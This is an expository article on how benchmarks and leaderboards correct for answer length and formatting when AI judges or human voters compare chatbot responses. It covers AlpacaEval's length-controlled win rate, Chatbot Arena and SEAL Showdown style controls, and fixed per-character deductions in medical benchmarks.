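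To test whether the new ranking was better, Dubois and colleagues compared it with Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, the p-value for this improvement was 0.07, so the evidence is only suggestive. Rank correlation also measures only the order of the models, so it would not reveal whether the length-controlled win rates were all too high.

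They also tested two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one for instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for those where it is shorter. If a model wins 60 percent of the 700 comparisons where its answer is longer and 30 percent of the 105 where it is shorter, its raw rate is 56 percent and its balanced rate is 45 percent. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw rate by a logistic function of the average length difference.

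| Method | Points gained by truncation | Spread across the three prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

The balanced rate is easy to understand, but it weights both groups equally regardless of size. An attacker who truncates every bad answer leaves only good ones in the "longer" group, which probably explains the 40.8 points. The rate is also undefined for a model that always writes more than the baseline, which makes the lack of overlap obvious. The regression still returns a number in that case.

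The normalized rate resists truncation best and doesn't need a regression for each model. But the result is no longer a win rate, so two models' scores against each other may not sum to 100 percent.

### Why concise answers still lose

Concise prompts lowered the length-controlled win rate of all six models, and each model's loss was larger than any gain from the detailed prompt. The baseline model lost 8.1 points with the concise prompt and gained 1.6 with the detailed one.

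Part of the reason is that, before the correction, the concise prompt lowered the baseline model's win rate more than the detailed prompt raised it. In log-odds, the drop was 1.21 and the increase was 0.59. The correction also removed only about 73 percent of the drop, compared with 89 percent of the increase.

A judge whose preference for longer responses levels off would produce the first pattern. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had the baseline model answer all 805 instructions again in each of five length ranges. The same judge compared each new set with the model's ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

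| Requested words | Mean words written | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

These five points approximate a response curve for an AI judge, although the requests changed content along with length. The raw win rate rises by about 13 points per 100 words at first, then by 8, then 5, and falls after about 700 words. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent. Ten reward models showed a similar asymmetry, with average scores of 1.2 for concise answers, 3.2 for ordinary ones and 4.1 for detailed ones.

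The correction could remove less of the loss from concise answers because those answers leave out useful content. If they do so on nearly every instruction, whatever their exact length, the regression assigns the loss to the model term, which is correct because the answers really are worse. The regression's penalty could also wrongly leave part of the length effect in the model term. This could happen if almost all the concise answers are much shorter than the baseline's, because the length term then hardly varies. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Padding the concise answers to the baseline's length without adding content would help distinguish them, since a judge that still preferred the baseline would be responding to something other than length.

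In the last row of the table, the correction fails in the other direction. Between the fourth and fifth sets of answers, the raw rate fell by 4 points and the controlled rate by 18. Answers of 900 words are nearly always much longer than the baseline's, so the regression was fitted on few comparisons of near-equal length. The correction for a model that writes very long answers could therefore be too large or too small, and the reported rate would not show which.

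### The objection from information

Hu and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to adjust for length after the judge has made its choices. They divide the quality of an answer into two parts. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure with conditional entropy. They assume that

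$$\text{quality}\;\propto\;\text{desirability}+\text{information mass}$$

On this account, long answers win mostly because they contain more information. In one test, Hu and colleagues pasted the same answer three times. This tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50 percent. When they asked for detailed answers instead, information mass rose and the win rate reached 65.8 percent.

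The first test is good evidence that this judge doesn't reward answers for length alone, though few chatbots pad their answers so crudely. The broader theory is harder to test. The sum in the formula is an assumption, and the entropy measure rises with word count, so it can't show whether the added information is useful to the reader.

Hu and colleagues' main evidence against the controlled rate comes from 25 raters who work or do research in the tech industry. They divided the 805 comparisons into eight parts and assigned each part to five raters. When GPT-4 Turbo answered concisely, the raters preferred its answer to the ordinary baseline answer 10.8 percent of the time. The judge's raw win rate was 16.0 percent, and length control raised it to 35.2 percent, further from the human rate.

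They propose AdapAlpaca, which changes the baseline instead of the score. It compares each of the tested model's answers with a reference answer from the same length range, taken from the five sets described above. Across three models and three prompts, the judge's win rate on these comparisons was always within 1.2 points of the human win rate.

A defender of the controlled rate can reply that the two numbers measure different things. The raters judged the concise answers as written, including any omissions. The controlled rate predicts how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. A good model can lose badly because its answers are short, so 10.8 and 35.2 could both be correct.

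The human ratings of length-matched answers allow a partial test of this reply. The "enhanced" prompt asks for answers that are detailed, relevant and logical.

| Model and prompt | Human raters, original baseline | Human raters, length-matched baseline | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8 | 29.6 | 35.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6 | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, enhanced | 66.7 | 58.9 | 49.4 |
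| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7 | 7.2 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1 | 42.0 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 53.5 | 51.6 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B, concise | 9.2 | 8.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B, enhanced | 46.6 | 43.2 | 40.6 |

Length differences explain most of the disagreement for GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers, because matching the lengths raises the human figure from 10.8 to 29.6 percent, much closer to the controlled rate. They explain almost none of it for Llama and Qwen, whose human figures stay below 10 percent even with matched lengths.

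Matching at a short length still differs from matching at the baseline's length. Llama's ordinary answers had a raw win rate of 34.3 percent with this judge, so 25.7 percent is a believable estimate for Llama at the baseline's length. The matching is also coarse, since a 40-word answer and a 190-word answer fall in the same range. The references in that range average 146 words, so concise answers may still have been the shorter ones in many "matched" pairs.

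With the longer answers, the controlled rate is 1.5 to 9.5 points below the matched human figure in all six cases. The enhanced prompt is the clearest example. Human raters thought it improved GPT-4 Turbo's answers even against references of similar length, but the controlled rate fell slightly below 50 percent. This supports the claim that the correction removes credit for useful content as well as for length.

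Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an AdapAlpaca reference to a given length can change its quality. Models that write different amounts are also compared with different references, so a 40 percent win rate against 150-word answers may not be equivalent to 40 percent against 500-word answers. The length-controlled win rate uses the same baseline for every model, which suits a leaderboard. Matched references are better for checking whether a particular improvement remains when answers are equally long. Hu and colleagues used them to study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO made three chatbots' answers longer and raised their raw win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. Against matched references, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so most of the improvement remained.

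*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) makes the more basic objection that many questions have no well-defined expected length. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 8B to follow length limits, and changing only the limit moved its length-controlled win rate between 23 and 29 percent. They propose stating a length limit in the prompt, so that both models are given the same limit and the evaluation doesn't have to estimate how either would have done at another length.

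### How researchers use the rate in 2025 and 2026

Papers on training methods now routinely report the controlled rate, usually next to the raw one. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports the controlled rate because it correlates with Chatbot Arena. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and its variant of DPO improved the controlled rate for two of them.

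Reporting both raw and length-controlled win rates can change a paper's conclusion. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), most of the training methods raised a small model's raw win rate, but many of them lowered its length-controlled rate. The best method reached about 36 percent raw and about 17 percent length-controlled. A correction this large is a good reason to check how many answers were close to the baseline in length.

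Some papers draw conclusions from the length-controlled win rate minus the raw win rate. *AdaDPO* (2026) compares a variant of DPO with the original at 16 combinations of settings. This difference was larger for the variant in 14 of them, which the paper takes as the most direct evidence of reduced length exploitation. The variant's answers were also shorter in 12 of the 16, so the interpretation may well be right. But the difference tends to be positive for any model that writes less than the baseline, whether or not its training avoided exploiting length. It also shrinks as win rates move away from 50 percent, so average answer length is simpler evidence.

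*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) attributes one model's low score to the length correction, because its answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a comparison model. However, the correction removes only the advantage that the regression attributes to length, rather than applying a fixed penalty, so a model that gained exactly that much by writing more would keep the same controlled rate. With a coefficient of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1,000 characters, going from equal length to 200 extra characters would change the win rate by at most 4 percentage points.

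Researchers have also used the method for other tasks. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same three-part regression to evaluate personalized answers. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies it to translation, where the length-controlled and raw win rates differed by only 1 or 2 points. A small correction makes sense because the source text largely determines the length of a translation. The translation paper says the method needs about 400 items per comparison and reports only raw rates for smaller sets.

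For judges that give scores instead of choosing a winner, *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) fits a linear regression with terms for the generation method, the model and the length, then removes the length term. The regression has one linear length effect for all methods, so the difference between two methods is the same whatever length they are compared at. This makes the result easy to interpret, but it assumes that each extra word changes the score by the same amount for every method and at every length.

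According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the latest official version of the original leaderboard dates from December 27, 2024, and includes no frontier models from 2026. EvalScope's *alpaca eval* page says that its version of the benchmark reports only the raw win rate. Papers that cite an "AlpacaEval win rate" may therefore be reporting different quantities, so readers need to check which rate each paper used.

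## Length penalties and style coefficients in benchmark scores

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model it tests. Two other adjustments apply the same coefficient to all models. Leaderboards built on head-to-head votes add style differences to the Bradley–Terry model, and some medical benchmarks subtract a fixed amount per character from a score. With a shared coefficient, the score of a model that never writes short answers can still be corrected, because the missing comparisons come from other models' answers. This assumes that extra length has the same effect whichever model wrote the answer.

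### Style terms in a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes into a strength $\beta$ for each model. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added style to this regression:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big),\qquad z_k=\text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_k^A-f_k^B}{f_k^A+f_k^B}\right)$$

Here $f_k^A$ is the value of feature $k$ for answer A. The four features are the numbers of tokens, markdown headers, bold phrases and list items. The leaderboard ranks models by $\beta$, their strength after controlling for these features.

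Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens have a ratio of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens have a ratio of 0.33. Any doubling gives 0.33, so the length term behaves much like a logarithm. If only one answer has a list, the ratio is 1 whether that list has one item or twelve, so the list term mostly captures the presence of a list. When both answers have lists, it mostly captures the relative number of items.

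LMSYS fitted the regression with different sets of features:

| Features in the regression | Length | List items | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If "normalize" means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, one standard deviation of extra length raises a response's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50 to 56 percent. One standard deviation of extra list items raises it to 51 percent. These figures describe human voters. Arena-Hard v2, an automated benchmark, offers similar controls for length and markdown but fits them to an AI judge's verdicts, so its coefficients can differ.

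The controls changed many ranks on the overall leaderboard, although the top model stayed the same:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained two places from the length control and eight from the markdown control, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. A model's correction depends on the coefficient multiplied by how far the model's style differs from its opponents', so a small coefficient can have a large effect on a model that uses unusually little formatting. On a separate leaderboard for hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th with both controls, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

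### Reading one coefficient with the others held fixed

The list coefficient falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length enters the regression, although the votes are the same. Answers with more list items also tend to be longer, so a regression without length counts part of the length effect as an effect of lists. In a linear regression the relationship is exact:

$$\gamma_{\text{list, without length}}=\gamma_{\text{list, with length}}+\gamma_{\text{length}}\,\delta$$

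where $\delta$ is how much length rises per unit of list items when headers and bold text stay fixed. The formula is only approximate for win probabilities, but it gives $\delta\approx(0.111-0.031)/0.249=0.32$. An answer with one standard deviation more list items was about a third of a standard deviation longer.

The coefficient of 0.031 holds length fixed, so added list items replace prose. It therefore suits a developer who plans to reformat existing text. Someone who plans to add bullet points has to change both the length and list terms. Suppose two answers each have 400 tokens and four list items, and the ratios have hypothetical standard deviations of 0.3 for length and 0.6 for list items.

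| Change to answer A | Length ratio | List ratio | Predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat existing text as two more items | 0 | 0.20 | 50.3% |
| Write two more items, adding 100 tokens | 0.11 | 0.20 | 52.6% |

Almost all of the second gain comes from the length term. The coefficient of 0.111 would be a reasonable shortcut only if the new items added as many tokens as extra items usually do.

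A small coefficient for lists among Arena's voters doesn't imply that lists have a small effect on an AI judge. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with a list 76 percent of the time in the reformatting test by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues.

The length coefficient is itself confounded by answer quality, which the regression omits. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is both longer and more likely to be right.

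An analyst who has independent ratings of quality can add them to the regression and see how much of the length coefficient remains. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) did this in *Play Favorites* with nine AI judges and 5,364 answers that human annotators had also rated. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association effectively disappeared once the regression included the human ratings. This is good evidence that the judges favored length little more than the annotators did. Both groups could still be biased toward length, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge. Arena's scores already come from human votes, so the same test there would need a separate measure of quality, such as verified correctness.

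### Tone and loading time

In 2025, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) extended the controls to emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the tone of each chatbot's side of a conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent. Yet very negative answers also beat negative ones 65 percent of the time and neutral ones 54 percent. Arena suggests that some users had asked the chatbot to roast them. Giving each tone its own coefficient allows for this reversal, which a single slope from negative to positive would miss. Style is still hard to separate from substance, because a rude answer is correct when a user asks for insults, and controlling for tone takes away some of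 the credit for following the request.

The list of controls is likely to keep changing. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the four-feature method as a first step and plan randomized trials of length and markdown. A style-controlled rank is therefore hard to interpret without its date and the features it controls for.

Scale AI's leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, asks people to compare two answers in the middle of their own conversations. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), its main ranking controls for differences in token count, markdown elements and loading time, and for the model the person was already using. For length, it uses the plain difference in tokens instead of Chatbot Arena's ratio. Before these adjustments, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20 percent of the time, and one 2,000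 tokens longer won 67 percent. The remaining 13 percent were probably ties, which voters could also choose.

| Model | No style control | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

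Voters tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people see a longer wait as a sign of careful work, but says unmeasured factors could also explain the pattern. The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, fell to seventh place when the regression controlled only for loading time and to third when it controlled for all the measured factors. Long answers take longer to load, so loading time on its own was probably a proxy for length, much as list items were on Chatbot Arena.

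Controlling for loading time is questionable if the goal is to compare the quality of answers. When a model gives a better answer because it spent time reasoning, the control removes part of that improvement from its score. The control might still be useful for a different goal, which is to estimate how two models would compare if they were equally fast.

### A fixed deduction per character

The second adjustment applies to benchmarks that score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, apply the one in HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI benchmark of 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations with chatbots. If $s$ is the share of available points an answer earns and $\ell$ is its length in characters, the adjusted score is

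$$s_{\text{adj}}=s-c\,(\ell-2000),\qquad c=0.0000294$$

On a 100-point scale, an answer loses 2.9 points for every 1,000 characters above the reference length of 2,000 and gains 2.9 for every 1,000 below it. A 4,400-character answer is 2,400 characters over, so it loses $2400\times0.0000294=0.071$, or about 7 points. A 1,000-character answer gains 2.9 points. A 4,400-character answer that scored 60 before the adjustment therefore ties with a 2,000-character answer that scored 53.

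The length-penalty formula is easy to check and doesn't require a regression for each model. It can be used to correct a grader that rewards length itself, or to penalize length because clinicians have limited time to read. When a grader checks each criterion separately, filler should earn very little, so longer responses probably score higher mostly because they satisfy more criteria. Subtracting that increase penalizes content. A penalty may well be sensible, but its size should then depend on how much readers value brevity, which a regression of scores on length can't measure.

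### Estimating the deduction from verbosity prompts

Med Evidence Bench, the subject of *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, shows how researchers can estimate such a deduction. The benchmark's open-ended part has 852 short clinical scenarios and 365 laboratory reports, all in Chinese. An AI judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion in a physician-written rubric, and an answer with any safety-critical error scores zero.

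The researchers took a random third of these tasks and gave them to two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, with three instructions. One asked for a concise but complete interpretation, one simply for an interpretation and one for a detailed interpretation. From the first instruction to the last, DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 506 to 1,905 characters and Qwen's from 824 to 2,519. For each model and kind of task, the researchers fitted a line through the three pairs of mean length and score. The slopes, per 1,000 characters, were:

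| Kind of task | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (95% interval) | Qwen3.8-Max (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical scenarios | 0.079 (0.056 to 0.104) | 0.042 (0.024 to 0.060) |
| Laboratory reports | 0.052 (0.033 to 0.071) | 0.057 (0.033 to 0.083) |

The slopes average 0.058 points per 1,000 characters, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study used this average to adjust the scores of ten models on all the open-ended tasks. The reference length was the median length of the ten models' ordinary answers, which was 1,151 characters for scenarios and 1,730 for laboratory reports.

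The adjustment did not change the ranking on laboratory reports. On scenarios, the rank correlation between the original and adjusted scores was 0.93. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, whose answers averaged 2,181 characters, dropped from second to fourth as its score fell from 0.453 to 0.407. Kimi-K3, whose answers averaged 933 characters, rose from fourth to second as its score increased from 0.442 to 0.456.

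The researchers warn that their slope mixes the effects of length and content, because the instructions change both. They seem right to call the adjusted scores a sensitivity analysis that does not remove the influence of length. With only three points per line, it is also hard to tell whether the true relationship is curved.

The adjustment also cannot take a score below zero. Doubao's average length would imply a deduction of 0.059 on scenarios, but its score fell by only 0.046 because answers with few or no points could not lose the full amount. The bonus for short answers has no corresponding limit. A 151-character answer to a scenario gets an adjusted score of 0.058 even if it meets no criterion, provided it contains no safety-critical error.

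### When developers respond to the deduction

Cruz and Rey-Blanco built MDIA, a medical system in which several AI agents research a question, write an answer and check it. They grouped its answers to HealthBench Professional by length and reported a mean rubric score for three of the groups. The table applies the benchmark's deduction for length to those scores, on the assumption that they don't already include it and that answer lengths are near the middle of each group's range. For the shortest group, the length of 1,500 characters is a guess.

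| Answer length | Mean rubric score | Assumed length | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 characters | 0.47 | 1,500 | +0.015 | 0.48 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 0.68 | 2,500 | −0.015 | 0.67 |
| 4,000 to 5,000 | 0.71 | 4,500 | −0.074 | 0.64 |

Scores don't rise linearly with length. Between the first two groups, the score rises by about 0.21 per 1,000 characters, seven times the deduction. Between the second and third, it rises by 0.015 per 1,000, about half the deduction. A constant deduction therefore does little to discourage lengthening very short answers, but somewhere above 2,500 characters, adding more text lowers the net score.

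The groups contain different questions, so confounding may explain part of this curve. The shortest answers could include refusals, or responses to tasks that MDIA handled badly for other reasons. Cruz and Rey-Blanco believe the short answers scored poorly because they omitted specific clinical facts the rubrics required.

They then gave the system a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters per answer and instructed it to cut wordiness but keep doses, thresholds and warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters.

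Cutting 1,594 characters lowers the deduction by $1594\times0.0000294=0.047$. The score from GPT-5.4, the grader OpenAI used, rose by only 0.011, from 0.617 to 0.627. If both scores include the deduction, the shorter answers must have lost about 0.036 in rubric points, which suggests that many of them missed several more criteria. Cruz and Rey-Blanco conclude that the cap preserved the clinical content, because the number of answers with a score of zero fell from 83 to 80. But an answer can miss more criteria without its score falling to zero.

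The implied loss is 0.023 points per 1,000 characters removed, fairly close to the benchmark's 0.029. So the straight line may be a decent approximation for MDIA between about 2,800 and 4,400 characters, even though it fails below 2,000. The evidence is weak because each of the two scores has a standard error of about 0.023. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the score fell by 0.019 after the same change.

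It is unknown whether clinicians would prefer the shorter answers. Cruz and Rey-Blanco argue that the deduction can penalize references, caveats and patient-specific contraindications. They propose asking clinicians to validate the relationship between length and quality, testing a curve that levels off, and leaving references out of the character count. Leaving out references would be easy to implement, but it would give developers a reason to move ordinary text into them.

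### Carrying one slope to other models, prompts and lengths

A shared slope is safe when the relationship between length and score is close to a straight line over the lengths in question and has about the same slope for every model. On Med Evidence Bench's clinical scenarios, DeepSeek's slope was nearly twice Qwen's, so using their average would undercorrect DeepSeek and overcorrect Qwen. The slopes of the other eight models are unknown.

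The slope also depends on what a model leaves out when it writes less. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained GLM-4.7-Flash in several ways and tested it on Arena-Hard v2. Without length control, it scored 60.2 on hard prompts. Three training methods for controlling length each cut its output by about a third, averaged over that test and two others. One lowered the score only to 59.3, while the other two lowered it to 50.0 and 49.2. The token counts include the model's hidden reasoning, so they don't isolate the length of its answers.

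Slopes per character can't be compared directly between languages. Med Evidence Bench's per-character deduction is twice HealthBench Professional's, but a Chinese character usually conveys as much as several English letters. The two benchmarks also have different rubrics and graders, so the larger deduction doesn't mean that length matters more in Chinese.

For comparing two models, an auditor may not need a precise slope. Models A and B tie after the adjustment if the slope is

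$$c^*=\frac{s_A-s_B}{\ell_A-\ell_B}$$

ignoring the floor at zero. On Med Evidence Bench's scenarios, Doubao scored 0.011 more than Kimi-K3 and wrote 1,248 more characters, so any slope above 0.009 per 1,000 characters reverses their order. All four estimates are far above that. The reversal is therefore robust to the choice among those slopes.

The "unchanged" ranking on laboratory reports is more sensitive to the slope. GLM-5.3 scored 0.328 with 1,431 characters and GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.313 with 1,217. Their order reverses at a slope of 0.069, which is within the 95 percent intervals for both models' slopes on that kind of task. Publishing $c^*$ for neighboring models would show which ranks depend on the choice of slope.

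Close scores cause the same problem in training, where a chatbot learns from how each response's reward compares with the average for its group. Weng and colleagues applied one existing length control to stored groups of responses. With graded rewards, it reversed 11.7 percent of the training signals, so that the chatbot would learn to avoid a response it should have learned to produce, or the opposite. With the same rewards converted to pass or fail, it reversed 0.3 percent. Their own method uses quality alone to select which responses to encourage, then gives a bonus to the shorter ones among them. A benchmark could similarly use length only to separate models whose quality scores are statistically indistinguishable, which would avoid having to choose a slope.
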